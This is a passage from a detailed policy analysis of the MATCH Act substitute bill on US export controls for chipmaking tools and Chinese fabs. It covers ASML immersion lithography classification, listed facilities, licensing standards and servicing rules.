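The introduced bill already allowed officials to treat components as chokepoint equipment, but it did not tell them which ones to examine. The substitute names six kinds:

- **Electrostatic chucks** hold the wafer flat with an electric charge and help control its temperature. They work in a vacuum, where suction cannot.
- **Deep ultraviolet light sources**, such as those that Cymer makes for ASML, supply the light for DUV lithography machines.
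- **Radio frequency power generators** supply the energy that turns gas into plasma in etching and deposition tools. The review covers only "certain" generators, without specifying which.
- **Impedance matching networks** adjust the circuit between the generator and the plasma, so that the plasma absorbs the power instead of reflecting it back.
- **Optics** and **lasers** appear without further description.

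Parts like these matter because Chinese companies are building their own chipmaking machines. A ban on finished etchers gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy Chinese ones, which are harder to build if chucks and generators are banned too. Under the substitute's opening statement of policy, toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied components. The substitute separately restricts supplies to those toolmakers' factories, and a countrywide control on a component would also cover sales to distributors and other intermediaries in China.

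The six components named for review are not automatically restricted. Officials must assess "what, if any" equipment and components qualify, and they could decide that none of the six does. The substitute also lets companies submit information confidentially. Parts suppliers probably know best what their Chinese competitors can make, but they stand to lose sales if their products are listed.

The substitute makes it difficult to leave an item out. Officials would have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the US government has "no information indicating" that the item qualifies. A single credible intelligence report to the contrary could prevent certification.

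An apparent drafting error weakens this requirement. The provision refers to items listed in subsection (b)(1) and factories listed in (b)(2), but (b)(1) only covers how officials should judge China's production, and the components are listed in (b)(2). The same sentence later refers to items in subsection (b) as a whole, which suggests that the certification was meant to cover the components. The June version corrects the reference.

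## How did the restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines survive?

The introduced bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed on 2 April, listed "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines". The substitute does not contain the words "immersion" or "lithography", but it still restricts ASML's immersion machines countrywide, as Freifeld reported. It covers them through a cross-reference to classification number 3B993, with one condition removed.

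### The missing overlay limit

In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives posted for the committee meeting, chokepoint equipment includes any machine that meets the parameters of entry 3B993.f.1, "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2". The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that entry in December 2024. It covers machines that project a circuit pattern onto a wafer and meet three conditions:

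- **Wavelength (f.1.b):** the light source has a wavelength "equal to or longer than 193 nm".
- **Resolution (f.1.b.1):** the machine can print a pattern with a "Minimum Resolvable Feature size" of "45 nm or less".
- **Overlay (f.1.b.2):** its "dedicated chuck overlay" is "greater than 1.50 nm and less than or equal to 2.40 nm".

The wording of 3B001.f.1, the matching entry for newer machines, was the same in the August 2026 edition of the eCFR as in December 2024. So 3B993.f.1 had probably not changed either by 1 January 2026, the date the substitute uses.

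Resolution is the size of the finest detail a machine can print, and overlay is its alignment error between layers. Smaller is better for both. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. ASML's machines have two, and "dedicated" means the wafer sits on the same chuck for both layers, so the overlay figure excludes any mismatch between the chucks.

Under the existing rules, an immersion machine's classification number depends on its overlay, a measure of alignment precision. A machine with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less falls under 3B001, one between 1.50 and 2.40 nm falls under 3B993, and one above 2.40 nm falls under neither. Without the overlay condition, any machine that passes the wavelength and resolution tests is chokepoint equipment.

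The phrase "excluding the parameters" could also mean that the substitute leaves out machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, but then the clause would restrict nothing, because 3B993.f.1 covers only machines in that range. Freifeld's report also fits the first reading.

### Does this cover every immersion machine?

It covers practically all of them. The regulation uses the usual resolution formula with k₁ at its minimum:

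resolution = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

At a wavelength of 193 nm, a machine needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm. Modern immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which works out to 36 nm, slightly below the 38 nm that fabs achieve in practice. The best dry machines, which have air between the lens and the wafer, work out to 52 nm and so don't meet the 45 nm threshold.

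A few early immersion machines also miss the limit. ASML's first ones, from around 2004, had apertures below 1. Nikon's NSR-S609B, from 2006, had an aperture of 1.07, which works out to 45.1 nm and just misses the limit. The introduced bill would have covered these machines because it set no performance limits. The difference matters little, since the machines are about twenty years old.

Nikon is the other maker of immersion machines. Particle.news' *U.S. Lawmakers Unveil MATCH Act to Curb China’s Access to Chipmaking Tools* describes the market as led by ASML, with a smaller role for Nikon. The provision's test is based on performance and applies equally to Nikon's current machines, though press reports usually present the provision as a restriction on ASML.

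The restriction is also narrower than some reports suggest. ASML makes dry DUV machines too, which are not on the substitute's minimum list. A Chinese factory could keep buying them unless it was a listed facility or officials later added the machines to the list. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), citing CNBC, describes the bill more broadly, as halting ASML's DUV sales to Chinese chipmakers.

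The listing for older immersion machines also covers only "equipment", while the one for 3B001 and 3B002 covers "equipment or components". So a spare part for an older machine is not automatically chokepoint equipment, although servicing the machine would need a licence.

### Which machines already needed a licence?

Before the bill, ASML's immersion exports were only partly restricted, according to *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML needed a licence to ship its more advanced models to certain Chinese companies, but could still supply other parts of the Chinese market.

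The strictest restrictions applied to the NXT:2000i and later machines. The Netherlands has required a licence to export these outside the European Union since September 2023, and has in effect closed the Chinese market to them.

The United States acted before the Netherlands on the slightly older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a zero de minimis threshold for American content in this class of machine when the buyer would use it to make advanced chips. The Bureau exempted machines from countries that had their own control on them, and the Netherlands introduced such a control in September 2024. Van Gerven cites this sequence as evidence that Washington is willing to act when diplomacy fails.

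The Dutch requirement for these two models applies to all buyers, but the government decides case by case. ASML has continued to ship them to Chinese factories that make older chips. In practice, as van Gerven describes it, the requirement works much like an end-user control.

The remaining US rules barely affect shipments from the Netherlands. According to the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the US licensing rules as of June 2026, a machine under 3B001.f.1 needs a US licence to be shipped anywhere in China. But foreign-made machines are exempt if a non-Chinese company ships them from the Netherlands or Japan.

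Machines under 3B993 need a US licence only when they are going to specially marked companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally leaves direct shipments of these machines from the Netherlands to Dutch law, but it requires a licence if ASML sends one to a marked company from a country outside a group of close US partners, or transfers one to a marked company inside China.

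Neither country required a licence specifically for machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm, so ASML could sell them to any Chinese buyer that was not under restrictions.

| ASML model | Rated overlay | US classification | Rule for Chinese buyers before the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 3B001 | Dutch licence, in effect unavailable |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 3B001 | Dutch licence, in effect unavailable |
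| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 3B993 | Dutch licence, decided case by case |
| NXT:1950i | 2.5 nm | Neither | No licence specific to the model |

### What would a countrywide control add?

Under the substitute, all four models in the table would need a licence for any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial, unless the buyer was an existing foreign-owned factory.

This would change little for the NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i, which China already cannot buy. The main effect would be on the NXT:1980i. Before the bill, a Chinese factory making 28 nm chips, which fall short of the US threshold for advanced chips, could buy one with the Dutch government's approval. The substitute would make refusal the default, as it would for the NXT:1950i and other old machines, many of which are now sold second-hand.

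The control would also cover "in-country transfer", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one country. A Chinese factory would therefore need a licence to sell its immersion machine to another Chinese company, or to switch the machine from making older chips to making advanced ones. Outsiders would struggle to detect either change.

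In December 2024 the Bureau moved the older machines, now listed in 3B993.f.1, out of 3B001, along with several kinds of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. It wrote that such items, which older production lines also use, "do not warrant nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". The substitute would impose both on the immersion machines.

### How older machines print advanced chips

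The same machines can also make advanced chips by multiple patterning, the splitting of one dense layer over several exposures.

A fab can use an immersion machine to make lines 19 nm wide with 19 nm gaps, about half the size the machine can print in one exposure, by splitting the pattern between two masks. Each mask has every second line. The fab exposes the wafer through the first mask, develops the resist and etches the lines into a temporary layer called a hard mask. Then it coats the wafer with resist again, shifts the second pattern sideways by 38 nm so that its lines fall between the first ones, and exposes and etches those. A final etch transfers the combined pattern to the material underneath.

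The second set of lines has to land in the middle of the gaps between the first set, so overlay matters. If it lands 1.6 nm to one side, the rated overlay of the NXT:1980Di, the remaining gaps alternate between 17.4 and 20.6 nm, an error of about 8 percent. At the NXT:1950i's 2.5 nm, the error is 13 percent. Variations in line width add to the error, and if a gap becomes too narrow, neighbouring wires can touch or interfere with each other.

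Another method relies less on overlay. The fab prints one set of lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two strips of film for each line it printed. The thickness of the film determines the width of the strips. Doing this twice produces four lines from one. But the fab still needs more exposures to cut the lines into separate wires, and it has to position those cuts accurately.

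TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, put its first 7 nm process into mass production in 2018 without using EUV. For most of that process's development, ASML's newest immersion model was the NXT:1980i. So an overlay slightly above 1.50 nm does not rule out making 7 nm chips. The NXT:1980Di and NXT:2000i have the same resolution, and their rated overlays differ by only 0.2 nm, but existing rules treat them very differently.

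A layer that needs three exposures occupies a lithography machine for roughly three times as long as a layer that needs one, so the number of machines a fab has matters as well as their precision. Only some of a chip's layers need the finest lines, so a fab can print the less demanding layers on an NXT:1950i and keep its newer machines for the dense ones. Older machines can therefore increase the output of advanced chips. This is the best reason for removing the overlay limit instead of extending the countrywide control only to 2.40 nm.

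By dropping the rest of 3B993, the substitute leaves out some equipment that improves multiple patterning. This includes tools that measure the shape of a wafer or the alignment of its layers so that a lithography machine can correct its errors, and equipment for depositing carbon hard masks, which the Bureau describes as critical for multiple patterning. The substitute also omits 3D993, which covers software for designing chips to be made with multiple patterning. Chinese companies outside the existing end-user controls could still buy this equipment and software to get more from the immersion machines they already have.

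### The case for a countrywide rule

The argument for a countrywide control is that a machine sold to a permitted factory can still serve a barred one. The permitted factory's owner could send partly finished wafers there from an advanced fab for some of the exposures. The Bureau treats each building as a separate facility, but if a building is physically connected to an advanced fab, the Bureau presumes that both make advanced chips unless the exporter can show otherwise. That presumption does not cover unconnected buildings, even though a company can truck wafers between them.

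The buyer could also be a front for a restricted company. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* gives this gap as a reason for the bill. The Bureau already tells exporters to watch for warning signs, such as a new customer whose managers or senior engineers also work for a company on the Entity List, or a request for equipment that the supplier originally designed for a customer now on the list. These checks depend on a toolmaker investigating its own customers and turning down sales. Under a countrywide rule, the toolmaker would need a licence regardless of what it found.

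A permitted factory could also start making advanced chips itself, and its machines can be upgraded after delivery. A separate eCFR entry, 3B001.f.6, now restricts the sale of upgrades that give an immersion machine finer resolution and bring its overlay to 1.50 nm or below, but a control based on a machine's overlay at the time of sale may still underestimate what it can do later.

FDD Action (2026) called DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China’s AI supply chain", because few companies make the machines and the machines need constant servicing. Existing rules already kept the most advanced immersion models out of China, and the bill mainly added restrictions at the lower end, although FDD Action said it would tighten the rules on the "highest-end" DUV machines.

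### The case against it

The main objection is that the rule would also restrict ordinary chip production. Immersion machines are standard for making chips from about 45 nm down to 22 nm, including many processors and wireless chips for cars, televisions and home routers. Factories making chips at 65 nm and above mostly use dry machines, so the rule would have little effect on the oldest production lines. But a Chinese company would have much more trouble building a new 28 nm factory.

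Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office had announced that the sponsors meant to restrict this production too, and the substitute's limits on immersion machines still cover it. Existing factories would keep their machines, so the rule would mostly affect expansion and replacement.

Opponents of a blanket rule could argue for supervised sales instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried something similar in December 2024, with a licence exception for certain restricted factories that were not making advanced chips. Exporters had to notify the Bureau 45 days before shipping equipment, report its installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the factory was not using it for advanced chips. Only one company was eligible at first, and the exception excluded everything in 3B993, including the older immersion machines. The Bureau was evidently unwilling to rely on these checks for such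 equipment at factories it had already restricted, but it imposed no countrywide licence requirement and still allowed sales to other Chinese buyers.

As with etchers, a ban also gives Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy Chinese machines. Van Gerven mentions a report in the Korean newspaper JoongAng that SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker, was advertising an immersion machine that could make 10 nm chips and said the machine was already on sale. The report gave no specifications, so it doesn't show whether the machine is comparable to ASML's. ASML's machines would stay restricted even if SMEE's were comparable, because the substitute puts ASML's on its minimum list regardless of what China can make.

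The case for a countrywide control is strongest for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which are close in performance to models that China already cannot buy. It is weaker for machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm, because they mainly add capacity on less demanding layers and restricting them does just as much harm to factories making ordinary chips. Baumgartner could have kept the 2.40 nm limit and exempted the oldest machines. But toolmakers could then have designed new machines to fall just outside it, as Nvidia did with AI chips after the United States set performance limits in 2022.

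## Which Chinese chipmakers and factories remained covered?

The substitute still lists all factories in China that make advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. It also lists the sites of Chinese toolmakers and at least some factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It no longer names Huawei, Hua Hong or a long list of partners and past owners. A listed facility would lose access to nearly everything its foreign suppliers sell, including ordinary equipment that other Chinese factories could still buy.

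### How far the introduced bill reached

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covered many facilities because of their ties to particular companies, regardless of what they made. It covered any facility that "is or ever has been" owned or controlled by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, or "manufacturing at the direction of" one of them. The same terms applied to their subsidiaries and affiliates, and to anyone with a joint venture, a research agreement or an "other similar type of arrangement" with them.

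The sponsors wanted the bill to cover front companies and subsidiaries, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026). They also wanted to stop the five chip companies from buying tools for older factories and later moving the tools to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office summarised the provision as covering "all fabs" of the five companies, including subsidiaries and affiliates. The text covered much more than that, and this part of the definition was not limited to China. TSMC made processors for Huawei until 2020, so a regulator could have argued that its factories in Taiwan were covered because they had once manufactured at Huawei's direction. SMIC owned 70 percent of a chip factory in Avezzano, Italy, from 2016 to 2019, which would have been enough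 to list that factory permanently.

The clause on partners could also have undercut the exemption for foreign-owned factories, because that exemption applied only to the part of the definition about advanced chips. If a Korean chipmaker had a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, all of the Korean company's factories could have become listed facilities. The sponsors probably did not intend this. The clause also mistakenly referred to companies described in "paragraph (10)(B)", which does not exist.

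The substitute removes the language about past ownership, manufacturing at a company's direction, and research partners. This avoids the strangest results but makes evasion easier. A nominally independent factory that secretly works for Huawei would be a listed facility only if officials found that it made advanced chips.

### What is section 5949?

The substitute identifies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023, which became law in December 2022. Section 5949 restricts government purchasing, not exports. From 23 December 2027, it will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain the three companies' chips, according to *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposal from the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules. Agencies can keep using equipment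 they bought before then.

The purchasing ban is meant to protect government systems from hidden backdoors and supply disruptions. The MATCH Act uses only the ban's list of companies. The law firm Venable (2023) notes that the list includes "any subsidiary, affiliate, or successor" of the three, so the substitute still covers some affiliates.

Section 5949 also lets the Commerce or Defense Secretary extend its purchasing ban to companies with ties to the government of a country of concern. The substitute cites only the two subparagraphs that name the original three companies, so extending the ban to another company would not make its factories listed facilities.

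### Does "restricted" describe the factory or the company?

Under the substitute, whether these companies' factories are covered depends on U.S. controls. In the text the U.S. House of Representatives posted for the committee meeting, the clause covers any facility "of any entity described in section 5949(j)(3)(A) or (B)" that is "restricted by end-user or end-use U.S. controls" as of 1 January 2026. Grammatically, "restricted" could describe either the facility or the entity.

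Freifeld read the clause as applying to factories: "facilities barred by Washington from using American tools". ChinaTalk read it as covering the three companies as a whole, plus any factory making advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* also describes the restriction as applying to companies. None of these sources mentions the other reading.

The wording slightly favours reading "restricted" as describing the company rather than the facility. "Entity" is closer to "restricted" than "facility" is, and the next clause, on toolmakers, has the same structure, with a condition that clearly describes the company.

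One argument for the factory reading is that the condition would otherwise do little, because all three companies already faced some US restrictions by January 2026. But section 5949 also covers their affiliates, so the condition could separate restricted affiliates from unrestricted ones. A better argument is that the rest of the bill mainly concerns advanced production. The House Foreign Affairs Committee described the official review as one of "which facilities in China conduct advanced manufacturing". However, if the clause covered only advanced-chip factories, it would mostly repeat another part of the definition.

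The substitute cites a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) as an example of the controls it means, but this doesn't settle which chipmakers and factories remained covered. That rule mainly concerns the checks that contract chipmakers must make on their customers. Its account of earlier controls includes restrictions both on named companies and on making advanced chips.

The Commerce Department would have to choose a reading when it wrote the regulations. Both versions of the bill apply an existing provision that exempts export control rules from most ordinary court review, so the choice would be hard to challenge.

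### What this means for older-chip factories

The choice matters most for factories making older, or mature, chips. If such a factory is a listed facility, Tokyo Electron could not expect permission to sell it even an ordinary furnace or cleaning machine, and foreign companies would need a licence to service its tools. Otherwise, the bill restricts only the factory's purchases of chokepoint equipment.

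SMIC's older-chip factories are a difficult case. The U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List because of its relationships with China's military industry, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it whether the chips it makes are old or new. An older-chip SMIC factory is therefore arguably "restricted" even on the factory reading. But it isn't "barred", the word Freifeld used, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved many sales to SMIC. Officials would have to decide how severe a restriction must be to count.

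Some SMIC factories may belong to subsidiaries that are not themselves on the Entity List. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, but in November it suspended the rule for a year. So on 1 January 2026, the date the substitute uses, those restrictions did not automatically apply to an unlisted subsidiary's factory.

YMTC has been on the Entity List since December 2022, so its position is similar to SMIC's. CXMT was not on the list at the start of 2026, and the main US restrictions on its equipment purchases came from end-use controls on factories making advanced memory. A CXMT factory that made only older memory would therefore fall outside the clause on the factory reading, but it would probably be a listed facility on the company reading because CXMT's other factories are under restrictions.

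The table assumes that each factory is in China.

| Factory | Introduced bill | Substitute, factory reading | Substitute, company reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, making 7 nm chips | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| SMIC, making only older chips | Listed | Depends on what counts as "restricted" | Probably listed |
| CXMT, making only older memory | Listed | Not listed | Probably listed |
| Hua Hong, making 7 nm chips | Listed | Listed | Listed |
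| Hua Hong, making only older chips | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chinese toolmaker's factory | Listed | Listed | Listed |

Listing whole companies would make it harder for them to move tools from older factories to advanced ones. The countrywide controls would restrict such moves only for chokepoint equipment. But listing whole companies would also cut off tools to factories that really do make chips for cars and appliances.

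### What did dropping Huawei and Hua Hong change?

Hua Hong is China's second-largest contract chipmaker, and most of its factories make older chips. Those factories benefit most from the change because they could keep buying most ordinary equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, though they would still face the countrywide limits on immersion DUV machines and other chokepoint equipment.

Hua Hong's more advanced chipmaking would still be covered. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Huali, the group's contract chipmaking business, had been developing 7 nm chips at its Fab 6 site in Shanghai since the previous year, working with Huawei. Huali planned to produce a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Once Fab 6 was making those chips, it would be a listed facility under either version of the bill.

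Under the introduced bill, officials would only have had to show that Fab 6 belonged to Hua Hong, while under the substitute they would have to show that it was "engaged in the production" of advanced chips. Huali's website describes it as a 28 and 22 nm factory. A factory that is under construction or still developing a process might not count. Because a new factory buys much of its equipment before it makes chips for sale, the restriction could come after many of the tools have arrived.

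The Commerce Department acted sooner than that against Hua Hong. In the week of the committee vote, it ordered several equipment companies to stop certain shipments to Fab 6 and to another site, 8a, which is believed to be under construction, Freifeld reported on 28 April. The companies were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. She noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Naming Hua Hong in the bill would have pressured the allies to block sales of the foreign tools as well.

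The Commerce Department's orders would not by themselves bring Fab 6 under the clause on restricted facilities, because that clause applies only to the companies in section 5949 and the orders came after 1 January.

Huawei depends heavily on other companies' factories. Freifeld's sources said that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. A factory making those chips would be a listed facility because of what it makes, whether or not the bill names Huawei. Huawei also remains on the Entity List, and the substitute does not change the existing US rules on making chips for it. However, the substitute removes the automatic coverage of Huawei's other sites and of factories that make older chips for it.

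A Tom's Hardware article on the bill's limits on Commerce Department discretion does not reflect the change and still describes the bill as designating five Chinese semiconductor companies.

### Chinese toolmakers and the 15 deleted names

Both texts list the sites of every chipmaking toolmaker that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in a country of concern, even if the toolmaker doesn't supply an advanced factory or make advanced tools. In November 2025, McGuire (2025), a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, recommended a similar approach to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with broad countrywide restrictions and comprehensive ones on advanced Chinese factories and toolmakers. The substitute stays fairly close to that plan for factories, while the introduced bill went well beyond it.

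The introduced bill covered any "producer, manufacturer, or developer" of chipmaking equipment, but the substitute leaves out "developer". A start-up still working on its first lithography machine could argue that it isn't covered because it doesn't yet produce or manufacture anything.

The introduced bill's opening statement named 15 companies that "warrant comprehensive export controls": the five chip companies and ten toolmakers, including NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. The substitute drops all 15 names from that statement. Such statements express the view of Congress and impose no restrictions, so the deletion does not by itself exempt any company. The ten toolmakers' Chinese factories would still be listed facilities under the general clause. The deletion does remove a public accusation that these companies were especially important to China's use of civilian technology for military purposes.

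The substitute also removes Cuba from the countries of concern. This has little practical effect, because Cuba has no significant chip industry and is already under a US embargo. The Secretary of State could also add it back, since both texts let the Secretary designate other countries that are under a US arms embargo.

### The exemption for foreign-owned factories

Both the introduced bill and the substitute exempt factories in China that exist when the bill becomes law and remain foreign-owned and foreign-operated. Samsung has a large memory factory in Xi'an, SK hynix has factories in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC has one in Nanjing. The exemption keeps such factories out of the advanced-chip part of the definition of a listed facility and allows exports of chokepoint equipment to them despite the countrywide controls.

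A factory would lose the exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company. New foreign-owned factories would not qualify. Neither text explains whether a new building on an existing site counts as part of the old factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security already treats each building separately, so a company could not assume that the exemption covered the new building.

The substitute changes "fabrication facility" to "manufacturing facility", which could make it easier for plants that package finished chips to qualify. It leaves the age and ownership conditions unchanged.

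Both versions exempt a factory only if the company that owns and operates it and that company's ultimate parent are both headquartered outside the countries of concern. But foreign chipmakers usually run their Chinese factories through local subsidiaries. Samsung's factory in Xi'an, for example, belongs to a subsidiary based in that city. Taken literally, the condition would exclude many of the factories that the exemption seems designed to protect, so officials would probably look at the parent company instead.

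The exemption does not remove existing US licence requirements. At the end of 2025, Washington ended the standing permissions that had let Samsung and SK hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories, and instead approved shipments for 2026 under annual licences. In *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, a December 2026 article on the Korean news site Newsway, 고 (2026) still expected the MATCH Act to burden the two companies' Chinese factories and affect their moves to newer production processes. The April wording would generally exempt equipment for upgrading existing factories from the new controls, so the greater risk would be to new construction. 고 also reported that restrictions that slowed CXMT and YMTC could help the Korean companies keep their lead in memory chips.

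## How strictly would licences be judged, and what would that mean for particular sales?

The substitute allows officials to approve sales and repairs that the introduced bill would have required them to refuse. For exports, it replaces the policy of denial with a presumption of denial. For servicing, it still requires a licence but drops the standard for judging applications. As in the introduced bill, if an allied supplier country does not match the US controls, the United States must prohibit exports from that country to listed facilities.

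### How much room does each standard leave?

Neither text defines "policy of denial" or "presumption of denial", so their meanings depend on how the Bureau of Industry and Security has used the terms.

A policy of denial can have exceptions. The Bureau generally applies such a policy to exports to Russia, but it judges some applications case by case, including those involving flight safety, maritime safety and humanitarian needs, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The rules spell out these exceptions, and an applicant who fits none of them has few grounds to argue for a licence. The MATCH Act as introduced had only one built-in exception, for existing foreign-owned factories.

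Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can argue that a particular sale deserves approval. In 2020 guidance on a rule about sales to military users in China, the Bureau explained that "the presumption can be overcome" by showing "exclusive civil end use, consistent with U.S. national security interests", as quoted in WilmerHale's *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* (2020). The MATCH Act is a different measure, but a toolmaker supplying a factory that makes car chips could use the same argument. If officials routinely accepted it, the countrywide control on immersion DUV machines would work much like an end-use control.

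The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't always distinguish a policy of denial from a presumption of denial. Its *Entity List FAQs* (2025) refers to companies on the list as subject to "policies of denial", but its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) described most of them as having a presumption of denial.

Critics often cite past approvals as proof that the presumption of denial means little. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in its *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC in six months and denied fewer than 1 percent of licences. But the presumption probably never applied to most of those applications, because for SMIC it covered only "uniquely required" equipment. For Huawei, the Bureau likewise judged applications for certain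 foreign-made goods case by case if the goods could support only 4G or older networks, and applied the presumption to the rest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own statistics also don't isolate the applications that officials judged under a presumption of denial, so they don't show how often an applicant overcomes one. From 2018 to 2023, the Bureau and other agencies reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. They approved 2,641, which made up about two thirds of the applications and 38 percent of their total value. Many approvals came under the special policies for Huawei and SMIC, and the goods approved for Huawei included office furniture and exercise equipment. The Bureau also noted that exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed.

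The range of goods under the presumption matters as much as the standard itself. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives posted for the committee meeting applies the presumption to everything a listed facility buys that the United States can regulate, with no "uniquely required" limit. Taken literally, this means a supplier would have to overcome the presumption to sell an American office chair to an advanced SMIC factory.

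The substitute would also stop an administration from relaxing the standard for chokepoint equipment by regulation while the Act was in force. The Bureau made such a change for some AI chips in January 2026, when it moved the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). But the Bureau would still decide individual applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and a lenient administration could find that many applicants had overcome the presumption.

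An earlier House report proposed closing that gap by defining a presumption of denial to mean that officials refuse a licence "in essentially every instance", according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*. Under that definition, the change from a policy of denial to a presumption of denial would hardly matter.

McCaul's bill on "is informed" letters takes a weaker approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 90 days after enactment to publish the "standards and factors" for officials to consider under a presumption of denial. The text leaves the department to decide what the standard is, although the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul presented this as enforcing the standard. If both bills became law, the MATCH Act's strictness could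 depend heavily on what the department published.

### What remained prohibited

If an ally's controls fall short, both texts direct the US government to apply controls "prohibiting" exports from that country to listed facilities. The substitute widens the clause slightly to cover re-exports and shipments from countries of concern.

In US export rules, a prohibition often applies only to exports without a licence, so "prohibiting" may not mean a total ban. The existing rule on factories making advanced chips has a "General prohibition" of that kind (Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*). The substitute requires officials to certify each year that they or an ally review applications for exports to listed facilities under a presumption of denial. That requirement would make little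 sense if nobody could get a licence.

A total ban is still the better reading. The drafters used the words "require a license" in the preceding clause, on servicing, but chose stronger wording for exports. Freifeld also described the provision as a prohibition.

Under the substitute, ASML could face stricter limits than American toolmakers. If the Netherlands did not match the US controls, ASML could not sell to a listed facility at all. American toolmakers could still apply for a licence to supply the same factory, because the substitute requires only "comprehensive" restrictions on them. The Dutch government could avoid the ban on ASML by adopting its own presumption of denial.

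### What counts as servicing?

Both texts define servicing in the same broad terms, including installing, calibrating, testing, repairing and refurbishing a machine, updating its software, and training its operators. The definition also covers remote work, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands would be servicing a machine in a Shanghai factory by diagnosing a fault over the internet or by talking the factory's own technicians through the repair.

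Besides keeping machines in working order, the definition covers "process adjustments" and "application support engineering", meaning help with getting good results from a machine on a particular chip. Toolmakers learn a lot from working with many customers, so their advice can reduce the number of faulty chips even when nothing is broken.

The restrictions would apply to all equipment in listed facilities and to chokepoint equipment anywhere in China. Under the introduced bill's policy of denial, ASML would therefore have had to stop maintaining immersion machines even in Chinese factories that make only older chips. Under the substitute, it would need licences for this work but could get them.

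A lithography machine needs this work because it has to place patterns to within a nanometre or two, and its accuracy drifts. The lens warms and changes shape slightly as light passes through it, and the laser, which fires thousands of pulses a second, gradually wears out. ChinaTalk notes that an ASML engineer usually replaces the laser with one from Cymer or its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised sellers of spare parts are common in the industry. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies could replace many foreign etching and deposition tools in time, but losing ASML's lithography machines might halt advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

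Public figures give only a rough idea of how many machines are at stake. Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, said in late 2023 that the company had installed nearly 1,400 lithography and measurement machines in mainland China. This total includes dry machines and doesn't show how many are in factories that the bill would list. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, 70 percent of them went to China, or about 90 more machines.

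ChinaTalk writes that allied companies earn as much as 25 percent of their income from servicing tools in China. That figure is too high for ASML, whose service and upgrade business in all countries brought in only about 23 percent of its revenue in 2024.

### What does a bare licence requirement do?

The substitute sets no standard for granting servicing licences, so the Commerce Department could approve nearly all applications, refuse nearly all, or decide case by case. At a minimum, toolmakers would have to tell the US government which machines they were maintaining and for whom.

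The delay could matter even when officials approved an application. In the 2022 budget year, applications for China took an average of about 77 days, compared with 40 for all countries, according to testimony reported by Shepardson. A factory would lose a lot of production if a broken lithography machine sat idle that long. But the Bureau's licences generally last four years, so ASML could apply in advance for permission to do routine work. A licensing policy that allowed this would disrupt the factories far less than one that required an application for each repair.

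The requirement may also be difficult to enforce abroad. The substitute suggests "clarifying" General Prohibition 10, though it also permits other methods. That US rule prohibits servicing an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. It covers a smuggled machine but not obviously one that ASML legally delivered in 2019, so the Commerce Department would probably need a new rule for most of the machines already in China.

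McCaul told the committee that China's progress would stop "if we stop the tools and the technicians", although the text the committee was considering no longer required officials to stop the technicians.

### The "same standard" clause

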